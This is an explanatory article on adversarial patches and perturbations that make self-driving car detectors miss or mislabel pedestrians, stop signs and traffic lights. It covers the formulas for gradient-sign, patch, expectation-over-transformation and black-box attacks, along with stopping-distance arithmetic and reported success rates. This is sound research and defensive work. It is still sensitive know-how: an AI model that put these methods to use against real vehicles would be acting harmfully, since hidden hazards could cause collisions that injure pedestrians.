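# Adversarial Examples Against Road-Hazard Detection in Self-Driving Cars

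## How a camera-based system detects a hazard, and how little time it has

A self-driving car must detect a hazard on the road ahead before it can brake or steer to avoid it. Cars do this with cameras, and in many designs also with lidar (laser ranging) and radar. A neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures, turns the camera images into a list of people, vehicles and signs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a neural network give a wrong output. On the road, the change is usually physical, such as a printed pattern on a sign, a shirt or the back of a truck. A pattern that is computed to mislead a network and confined to one area of the scene is usually called an adversarial patch.

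Researchers have known since about 2014 that deliberate changes to an image can fool deep neural networks, but the consequences for a car are less obvious. A road hazard is anything in or near the car's path that requires immediate braking or steering, such as a pedestrian, a stopped vehicle or debris. A wrong output does harm only if the car then fails to slow down or swerve in time, which also depends on the other software and machinery between the network and the brakes, and on the car's distance from the hazard.

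### From camera image to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The camera delivers still images, or frames, often about 20 a second, and each frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, represents a detection as a box, a class label and a confidence score. A correct detection of the pedestrian would be a tall, narrow box with the label "person" and a score of, say, 0.9.

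A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so the system discards those that score below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for things that are not there, and if it is too high, the system misses real objects that are small or dimly lit. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, discarded any stop-sign detection that scored below 0.20 on a single detector, and required an average of 0.75 across five detectors before treating the sign as reliably found. The threshold also makes an attack easier, because the attacker only has to push an object's score below the threshold, not all the way to zero. With a threshold of 0.20, a pedestrian who scores 0.19 does not appear in the output.

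Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any that overlap it by more than a set fraction, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box until no duplicates remain. Some newer detectors, including the DETR family in the NIST tests, don't use this step.

A single frame is poor evidence, so the boxes go to a tracker, software that links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory through brief misses. Many trackers decide when to add or drop an object by counting frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the settings in use. Baidu's Apollo driving software added an object only after detections in four consecutive frames and dropped it only after six consecutive misses. Autoware.AI,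 another driving package, required three detections and five misses, and one research tracker required four detections and forty misses.

A planner predicts where each tracked object will go, then picks a path and a speed. A controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the brakes take a moment to respond. Each stage assumes that the previous stage's output is correct, which Khan and colleagues call a critical trust assumption. If the detector loses a pedestrian, the planner therefore leaves that pedestrian out of its calculations too. Sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and radar data into one picture of the surroundings, can provide a check that does not rely on the camera alone. However, few of the 48 studies in the survey test attacks on a fused system, so most of the published evidence concerns one sensor at a time.

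### Objects the detector has a name for

A detector can label only the classes in its training data. All the detectors in the NIST study were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs whose labels include people, cars, bicycles and stop signs. COCO has no label for a shredded tyre or a load of timber on the carriageway. Even without an attack, a detector faced with one of these may draw no box, or it may label the object as the class it most resembles, with a score too low to pass the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues regard unfamiliar objects as an open research problem, because the only remedy they know of is more training data and no collection can cover every road condition. Other researchers build detectors for obstacles that belong to no known class, and lidar can measure the distance to a solid surface without classifying the object.

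A patch can suppress a "person" box that the detector would otherwise have drawn. But a success rate for hiding lost cargo means little unless the detector found the cargo without the patch.

### Missed, misnamed or misplaced

The most direct error is the missed object. A hiding attack makes the system fail to report something that is there, so the planner has no reason to brake. (An appearing attack does the reverse, and can make a car brake for nothing.)

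A misnamed object still has a box, but the wrong label. In one example from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a physical patch changed a detector's top label for a bicycle from "bicycle", with a score of 0.95, to "motorbike", with a score of 0.36. A car would probably brake for either, but its planner may predict that a motorbike will move much faster. Labeling a pedestrian as a stationary object is worse, because the planner may not predict any movement. The low score also matters, because a system with a threshold of 0.20 would keep the "motorbike" detection, but one with a threshold of 0.75 would discard it and miss the bicycle entirely.

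A system can also label an object correctly but misjudge its distance. With a single camera, the simplest way to estimate distance uses similar triangles: D = fL/s, where D is the distance, f is the focal length of the camera, L is the object's real height and s is its height in the image. If an attack shrinks the box around a car to two-thirds of its proper height, the system places a car that is 20 m away at 30 m. Real systems use more cues, but if they overestimate the distance, the planner likewise brakes too late or too gently.

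NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which change to the image will lower a given score fastest. A black-box attacker can see only the network's outputs, or nothing at all. The bicycle patch came from a black-box method that needs the detector's scores, which a stranger at the roadside would not normally have. That stranger would have to compute the patch on another network and rely on transfer, meaning that the patch also works on the network in the car. Wang and colleagues printed a published stop-sign attack designed for the detector Faster R-CNN and tested it on a different trained copy of that detector. It succeeded in about 5% of frames, and they suspected poor transfer was the reason.

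Most of these studies report an attack success rate, typically the share of frames in which the detector makes the intended error. What matters to a pedestrian is the system-level violation rate, the share of drives in which the car breaks a rule or crashes. The two rates can differ greatly. In the same 2023 work, the strongest existing attack hid a stop sign from the detector with an average success rate of 71%, yet the simulated car stopped properly in every run at 25 to 35 mph. This is partly because the average gives equal weight to nine distance bands, and in five of them, all beyond 20 m, the detector (YOLO v2, an old model) also missed the unaltered sign. Close to the sign, where detection still mattered, the attack mostly failed. A tracker makes an attack harder still. According to *ControlLoc* (2024), an attack on the detector alone must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive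 frames.

### How far a car travels before it stops

A detection is useful only while there is road left to act on it. The stopping distance runs from the hazard's coming into view until the car stands still:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the total delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers at speed v during the delay. The second is the distance it covers while braking, since a car that slows evenly from v to zero takes v/a seconds and averages half its initial speed. Weng and Yun (2026) use the same formula in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, measuring the delay from sensing to actuation.

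At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, and with firm braking of 6 m/s², the braking term comes to about 15 m. Every 0.1 s of delay adds 1.3 m. Because the braking term grows with the square of the speed, the picture worsens quickly on faster roads:

| Speed | Braking alone | With 0.3 s delay | With 0.9 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 4.8 m | 7.1 m | 11.7 m |
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 13.8 m | 20.5 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 19.0 m | 27.1 m |
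| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 25.1 m | 34.5 m |
| 45 mph | 33.7 m | 39.8 m | 51.8 m |

These figures are for dry roads. With a one-second reaction time and somewhat harder braking, Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance from 30 mph of 25.8 m on dry asphalt and 50.7 m on wet. They use these distances to test perception. The detectors' average confidence in the sign must reach the threshold before the car comes within its stopping distance, and must not fall below it afterwards. A detector that first finds the sign at 12 m is correct by the usual scoring of images, but a car travelling at 30 mph can no longer stop before reaching the sign.

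The delay t depends on the car and on what the measurement includes. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 ms for the software of one autonomous racing car, against 600 to 700 ms for typical human drivers. The network's computing time may be a small part of the total. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes nearly 400 ms of a remotely driven car's 500 ms delay to the camera and to the vehicle's own response to commands, which a faster detector would not shorten. The NIST paper quotes averages of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, with a wide spread. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 to 12 m during these delays.

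Delay can lengthen a stop, and it probably also makes a car drift off its line, because the car is steering by old images. Weng and Yun ran an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns camera images into control commands, through simulated towns and delayed each new command by a set time. With up to 100 ms of added delay, 0 to 25% of runs had a collision, depending on the version of the model. The share jumped at 150 ms and reached 83 to 100% at 200 ms. Each version had only a dozen runs per setting, and the longer delays came with less frequent commands, so 150 ms is not a general limit.

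If the available braking distance b is too short for the car to stop, it hits the hazard at √(v² − 2ab). At 30 mph, a car that starts to brake 10 m from the hazard hits it at about 7.7 m/s, or 17 mph. Even if the car needs only one more metre to stop, it hits the hazard at 3.5 m/s.

This arithmetic shows how a brief detection failure can cause a collision. If a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph with a total delay of 0.3 s, the car stops with a metre to spare. If an attack hides the pedestrian for the first 0.2 s, which is four frames at 20 frames a second, the car hits them at 4.5 m/s. If it hides the pedestrian for 0.6 s, the car hits them at 9.2 m/s, more than two-thirds of its original speed, even though the detector has by then correctly detected them for several frames.

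### Stop signs and sudden hazards

Most published tests use stop signs rather than pedestrians or debris. Wang and colleagues call stop signs the most extensively studied target for physical hiding attacks on cars. Stop signs suit these tests because they are flat and easy to print on, every common detector has a class for them, and a car that rolls past the line has clearly broken a rule. Two road tests published in August 2026 still used a stop sign. A car with a camera approached it from 20 m in *AdROD* (2026) and from 50 m in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). In the second test, the patch fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m.

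A stop sign stands still and is visible from afar, so the car has many chances to detect it. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that a pattern that works at one distance tends to fail at others, so the car will detect the sign in many frames as it approaches, and a simple majority vote over recent frames should be enough to identify it. Later attacks work over a wider range of distances, but the advantage of a long approach remains. The car's stored map may also include the sign. Nick Frosst of Google Brain objected more bluntly that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply remove it. That objection is fair for signs but doesn't extend to pedestrians, because removing a pedestrian also removes the danger.

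The camera captures far fewer frames of a hazard that appears suddenly. In the 2023 road recordings, the detector YOLO v5 began to pick up an untouched stop sign at 35 to 40 m and found it in every frame within 20 m. A car at 30 mph takes 1.9 s to drive from 40 m to 15 m, by which point it must be braking, and the camera delivers about 37 frames in that time. If a pedestrian appears at 20 m, the car has only 5 m before it must be braking, which leaves 0.37 s, or seven frames, for detection, tracking, planning and the response of the brakes.

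The tracker also has no earlier detection to keep in memory, so here its counting rule delays the car's response. Suppose the tracker uses Apollo's numbers and the detector misses the object in half of all frames at random. If the tracker already holds the object, it drops it after six misses in a row, which take 126 frames on average, or more than six seconds. If the object is new, the tracker confirms it after four detections in a row, which take 30 frames on average, or 1.5 s. At 30 mph the car covers 20 m in that time. The same mediocre attack that barely affects the approach to a stop sign could therefore delay the response to a pedestrian until the collision. Real misses come in clusters, and some planners may react to a detection before the tracker confirms it, so the true difference between the two cases could be smaller or larger. The same delay would apply to the pop-up stop signs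 on school buses and at road works that Vassilev and colleagues mention.

On January 23, 2026, a driverless car struck a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, with no attack involved. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes how she crossed at a rapid pace between two stopped vehicles while the car approached at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a statement by the car's operator, the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds are the company's own figures, and the second comes from its model. If they are accurate, missing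 seven frames, or 0.35 s, would have removed the benefit. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 2.7 m to slow from 14 to 6 mph, and at 17 mph it covers that distance in 0.35 s.

Simulations give a rough idea of how much time a car has when a hidden road user appears. In 80 simulated crashes between vehicles that had been out of each other's sight, *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) found that impact came 0.5 to 3.0 s after the vehicles first became visible to each other, with a mean of 1.65 s. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic so that each came into view a chosen time before it would meet the car. With one planner, PDM-Closed, the rate of collisions with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5% as this interval grew from one second to three. A second planner, LatentDriver, collided more often with the longer interval, apparently because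 with the shorter one the car had often passed before the cyclist arrived. The cyclists also moved faster when the interval was shorter, so time alone does not explain the results.

The simulator gave these planners the position of every visible road user, so the results show what is possible with perfect perception. For each encounter, Ma and colleagues searched a library of 1,316 braking and swerving manoeuvres for one that would avoid the collision, with full knowledge of how everyone else would move. In 484 of the encounters, a safe manoeuvre existed when the hazard came into view. After 0.3 s one still existed in 85% of them, and after 0.5 s in 78%. In other encounters, the search found no safe manoeuvre once the hazard was visible, and the car could have avoided the collision only by slowing down or moving over beforehand. In such cases, hiding the hazard from the detector could not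 cause the collision, though it could make the impact harder.

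## What theory explains: how a changed image makes an object vanish from the output

To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to lower the score of every box the detector draws around them. The detector computes those scores from more than 500,000 pixel values, even for a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels. Negligible changes to each value can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it the same way.

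### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They studied classifiers, networks that give a whole image one label, and searched for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

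The length ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the limits 0 and 1 keep the result a valid image. Finding the exact minimum for a deep network is too hard, so they used an approximate search, which found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one test, such changes stopped a car-recognition network from recognising randomly chosen cars. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise so strong that people could hardly read them still left 51% of the answers correct, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as large left none correct.

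Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit, and early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the networks are instead too linear.

Their argument starts from the simplest possible scorer, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

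z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Here b is a constant. If an attacker changes each value by ηᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢηᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker lowers the score most by setting ηᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ), which moves each value down by ε where its weight is positive and up by ε where its weight is negative. The score then drops by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. The drop grows with the number of values even though no single value changes by more than ε.

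Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 50 by 100 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 15,000. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.025 and that the score z is 2.2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a confidence of 0.90. If the attacker changes each value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers z, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, z falls by 0.01 × 0.025 × 15,000 = 3.75, to −1.55. The confidence drops to 0.17, and a system with a threshold of 0.20 deletes the box. If the same changes have random signs, they nearly cancel out, so z typically moves by about 0.03 and the confidence stays at 0.90.

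Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It gives the rate at which the loss J, a measure of how wrong the output is, rises with each pixel value. The attack becomes

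η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

### From a bounded change to a patch

The fast method takes a single step. In general, the attacker solves a bounded optimisation problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Projected gradient descent, a common way to solve the problem, takes many small steps along the gradient and, after each step, trims any change that exceeds the bound.

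An attacker can target different parts of a detector's loss. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, split the loss of YOLO v4 into parts for objectness (the probability that a box contains any object), location and class. YOLO scores a box by multiplying its objectness by the probability of its class. If both are 0.95, the score is 0.90, and lowering either to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.19. On KITTI, a collection of driving images with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, Choi and Tian found attacks on objectness 45% more effective than attacks on the other parts. They think this is because the image changes that spoil the class have a different direction from those that spoil the location, while the changes that lower objectness lie between the two.

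These attacks alter every pixel of a recorded image, which somebody at the roadside cannot do. A patch alters only one area, but there it can change the pixels completely. *AdROD* gives the usual formula:

x′ = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

P is the pattern, and A rotates, scales and places it as it would appear to the camera. M is a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term fills the masked area with the pattern, and the second keeps the original image x everywhere else.

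In the example with the pedestrian, the attacker has to lower z by about 3.6 to reach the threshold. If a patch can change a colour value by 0.5 instead of 0.01, each value contributes up to 0.0125, and about 290 values are enough. That is fewer than 100 pixels, or 2% of the box. Real patches are usually much larger, because detectors are not linear and a camera never captures a print exactly.

To compute the pattern, the attacker minimises a hiding loss:

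L_hide = α·L_conf + L_colors

L_conf falls as the detector becomes less confident in the target. L_colors rises if the pattern looks unnatural or contains colours a printer cannot reproduce, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the object. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), where the goal was to hide people, L_conf is the highest objectness score in the image. The average would not work, because the system still detects a person if one box survives. The same paper splits the colour term into two parts, one penalising unprintable colours and the other penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

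Lowering only one of the detector's outputs may leave the others intact. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) therefore combines three losses, which target the confidence, the position and shape of the box, and how boxes interact when the system removes duplicates.

### Why a real object needs averaging over many views

In the linear example, the pattern works only if each of its values lines up with the weight it was computed for. If the image shifts by one pixel and neighbouring weights are unrelated, the pattern has no more effect than random noise, and that effect falls from 3.75 to about 0.03. Most detectors apply the same filters all over the image, so a shift alone affects them less. But changes in size, angle, lighting, focus and printed colour can all break the match. Early attacks often failed for this reason when the camera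 moved.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put these variations into the optimisation itself, a method they called expectation over transformation. For a classifier, they choose the altered object x′ to maximise

E[log P(yₜ | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or a complete simulated view of a three-dimensional object, and E is the average over all of them. P(yₜ | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label yₜ. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original by penalising d, the visible difference between them. At every step the program draws a few random views, computes the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern using the average gradient. For a hiding patch, the attacker instead minimises the average of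 L_hide, with a random A each time.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern computed in this way. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, and a turtle in two. They found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, so an attacker has to decide which views matter. According to *AdROD*, one well-known stop-sign attack chose the sizes of the sign uniformly at random, while a later one took them from recorded drives.

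This trade-off probably affects sudden hazards differently from stop signs. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a stop sign grows by a factor of 2.7 as the car drives from 40 m to 15 m away. A pedestrian who first appears at 20 m grows by only a third before the car reaches 15 m, so the attacker has a narrower range of distances to cover. But the attacker also has to handle the pedestrian's turning and arm movements and the folds in a printed shirt, none of which occur with a flat metal sign.

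The average also allows for failures. A pattern that works in 80% of views scores well even if the detector finds the object in every fifth frame. A tracker drops an object after an unbroken run of misses, which the averaged loss does not specifically reward.

### Why a pattern beside the object can hide it

A poster on a wall near a pedestrian can mislead many detectors, though not a person, because the detectors process the whole image in one pass. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) explains that in detectors such as YOLO, a dedicated unit in the last layer handles each location, but the earlier layers combine information from so wide an area that the unit's output depends on the entire image. This usually helps, since the surroundings are good evidence of what an object is. But it also means that, in terms of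 the linear example, the weights outside the pedestrian's box are not zero, so an attacker can use those too.

Saha and colleagues placed a patch in the top-left corner of images, where it touched none of the target objects and covered less than 6% of the area. They designed the patch to lower the score for one class, such as "person", and did not target objectness. Accuracy for the attacked classes fell from 76.0 to 55.4 mAP (mean average precision, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false boxes). A white patch or random noise in the same place made no difference.

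A patch can also lower mAP without hiding anything, by producing false boxes on itself. Saha and colleagues excluded these boxes from the count, so the drop they measured comes from the real objects. When they retrained the detector with a penalty for relying on anything outside an object's own box, the attack became less effective, which supports their explanation. A cruder remedy, redesigning the later layers to use smaller areas of the image, made the detector perform poorly on ordinary images.

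*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch meant to hide every object in an image at once. The method maximises the detector's ordinary training loss, to which every part of the image containing a real object contributes. It averages over images and over the patch's position, size, angle and brightness. A patch placed at random in the image reduced YOLO v3's mAP from 40.9 to 7.2 at a confidence threshold of 0.5. An earlier method, DPatch, had seemed almost as strong, but it allowed colour values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no printer or screen can produce. It lost most of its effect when Lee and Kolter enforced that range.

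Lee and Kolter also printed their patch and showed it to a webcam. It hid moving objects as long as the patch stayed still. It worked less well on objects further away, which required a larger patch, and it failed on objects the detector was sufficiently confident about. They raise the possibility that a single sign on the pavement could hide every pedestrian, but such a sign would have to overcome both limits. A hazard that has just come into view may be easier to hide, because the detector is often less confident about an object that is still partly hidden.

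### Attacking a network from its outputs alone

All of this requires the gradient, which a black-box attacker can only estimate from changes in the output. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, does this with random trial changes:

g ≈ (1/2σk) Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

Here s is the detector's score, each uᵢ is a random pattern, σ is a small step and k is the number of patterns. The attacker adds a random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another and compares the two scores. If the copy with the pattern added scores higher, the pattern points at least slightly along the gradient. The average of many patterns, each weighted by the difference in scores, approaches the true gradient.

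The estimate is poor when there are far fewer queries than values. With 15,000 values and 500 random patterns, or 1,000 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,500 values, the same number of queries gives about 0.5. A black-box attacker therefore has good reason to keep the patch small. The budget-aware method chooses the patch's position, texture and size together, and enlarges the patch according to how the attack is progressing. Averaging over viewpoints takes more queries, since each view needs its own.

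Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, call an attacker who can see the scores "grey-box" and one who can see only the final label "black-box". An attacker who sees neither must rely on transfer, which means crafting the adversarial example on another model and using it against the target.

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also found that they transfer between networks. They trained two small networks of similar design to read digits, and image changes computed to fool one fooled the other on 7% or 20% of the digits, depending on which network they started from. Larger random noise fooled neither. Some changes even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. A quirk of one network could hardly explain this, so any theory of why adversarial examples exist must also explain why they transfer.

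### Competing explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that slightly change every pixel of small images given to classifiers, so it applies only indirectly to attacks on detectors with printed patches.

If linearity is the cause, even the simplest models should be vulnerable, and they are. Adversarial examples should also fill broad regions instead of tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further and further along the same direction and found that it stayed misclassified over a wide range. They argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified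 an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 85% of the time. When the deep network was compared with a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was only 54%.

That less linear model also made its mistakes with an average confidence of just 1.2%. Low confidence is a fairly safe way for a classifier to fail, since the system can treat the answer as unreliable, but it is also what a hiding attack tries to cause in a detector.

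There is good evidence against the strict linear account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The small changes may still add up across regions if the slopes are similar, but a network is clearly not one linear function over the distance an attack covers. Linearity also does not explain why the network's weights favour patterns that mean nothing to people.

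In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that those patterns are real regularities in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so networks also learn fragile patterns that people don't notice.

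To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network would mistake it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify normal images. Different networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

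Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), but found the account incomplete because some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular trained network. To find these examples, they checked whether four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, reacted to the same change. With changes of up to 3/255 per value, about 40% of the successful attacks left the other copies almost unaffected, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. When attacks were designed to exploit only blind spots, small rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the correct label in 86% of cases.

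A printed patch makes large changes and has to survive such variations, so on this evidence it should rely mostly on shared features and transfer well. Lee and Kolter's patch fits this idea, because it developed zebra-like stripes although they had set no target class. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign attack does not fit, because it succeeded 5% of the time when transferred. Crawford and colleagues' copies were trained on the same images with the same settings, which would not usually be true of an attacker's detector and a car's. Wang and colleagues' attack also had to survive printing and a real camera.

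The feature account also implies that removing the fragile patterns from the training images should make a network robust without special training. This worked only partly. In Crawford and colleagues' version, a network trained on the cleaned images was right on 42% of images under attacks of up to 3/255, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it was right on 2%, compared with 62% for a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Crawford and colleagues conclude that the first network learned new fragile patterns from the cleaned images.

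A third explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple two-class model, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of network. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in this model, while robust accuracy needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of input values. For 15,000 input values, √d is about 122. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a model borrowed from physics also becomes more robust with more training examples.

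If a shortage of data is an important cause, detectors should be easiest to fool about objects that were rare in their training data, such as wheelchair users or overturned vehicles. Results for stop signs and ordinary cars would then understate the danger for unusual hazards. A shortage of data explains transfer less well, because it doesn't in itself make two networks fail in the same direction.

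Gorton and Lewis look instead at how a network stores features. It often represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons and interfere with one another. This is called superposition. In an ordinary image few features are active, so the interference is weak. But an attacker can activate many features by small amounts δᵢ. If feature i overlaps with the target feature by cᵢ, the combined disturbance is Σ δᵢcᵢ. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

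In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, and their results suggested that robust versions have less of it. If they are right, a robust detector would have to be larger or lose some accuracy on ordinary scenes, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

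*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard network and images with 3,072 values, this set extended in about 3,060 independent directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every possible image, so a small change to an image is enough to enter it. Networks with smaller sets should therefore be harder to fool, and a comparison of 18 networks supported this prediction. Even the most robust networks had sets far larger than the range of real photographs. The tests used classes such as cats and trucks, whereas an attack that hides an object has to move the image into the set for which a detector reports nothing.

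## Experiments on recorded images: which hazards can be hidden

Researchers can test an attack on a detector without a car, a printer or a road. They take stored images in which people have already marked the objects, and edit the pixels to add the attack's pattern where it would appear in the scene. Then they run the detector and count its errors. This puts nobody in danger, and researchers can test every attack on the same scenes, using thousands of images. The results depend heavily on what they count as an error and what they compare the error count with.

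### Stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars

In *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues tested ten combinations of object and pattern in this way, as part of their work on a defence that varies the detector from frame to frame. The detector was a small version of YOLO with a confidence threshold of 0.3, and they computed the patterns with full access to it. An attack succeeded if no box overlapped the object, if the label was wrong or if the box fitted the object poorly. Each image contained one attacked object. Without the defence, the success rates were as follows:

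| Object | Images | Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 256 from COCO | Three published attacks | 70%, 73%, 85% |
| Stop sign | 256 from COCO | Smooth-textured version of one of them | 38% |
| Person | 426 from COCO | Rectangular patch | 69% |
| Person | 426 from COCO | Square patch | 59% |
| Traffic light | 505 of their own | Wide patch | 73% |
| Traffic light | 505 of their own | Patch flush with the light | 44% |
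| Car | 218 of their own | Patch in a fixed position | 91% |
| Car | 218 of their own | Patch in a free position | 87% |

Cars have the highest rates, but they aren't necessarily the easiest hazard to hide, because patch size, patch position and the images all differ from one object to the next. The 426 people come from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, so most were probably not pedestrians in front of a car. The traffic lights and cars come from the team's own recordings, where many frames may show the same few objects. Changing the patch on the same object could matter as much as changing the object. A wider patch raised the rate for traffic lights from 44% to 73%, and a smoother texture roughly halved the rate for stop signs.

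The comparison also lacks a plain patch of the same size. Any patch covers part of the object, and this detector found only 51.5% of the objects in ordinary COCO images, so some of the errors might have occurred with a plain patch or no patch. The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an older experiment with a better baseline. It used only images in which the detector found every person before the attack. With a patch on or close to each person, the detector found 26.4% of them.

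Mislabeling a traffic light may be worse than missing it. A car whose map includes the light can slow down if the camera fails to detect it, but a red light labeled as green gives the car no reason to slow down. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed a patch under every traffic light in the image and trained it to make the detector label red lights as green. They also changed how the detector classified the arrows and other pictograms on the lights.

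Choi and Tian used many more images, but their attacks changed every pixel, by at most 2 to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They trained on half of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images and tested on the other half, and also tested on 3,028 COCO images with eight kinds of traffic object, from people to stop signs. Attacking objectness had almost as large an advantage on COCO (43.5%) as on KITTI. However, mAP averages over classes, so it does not show whether the detector missed mainly pedestrians or mainly cars.

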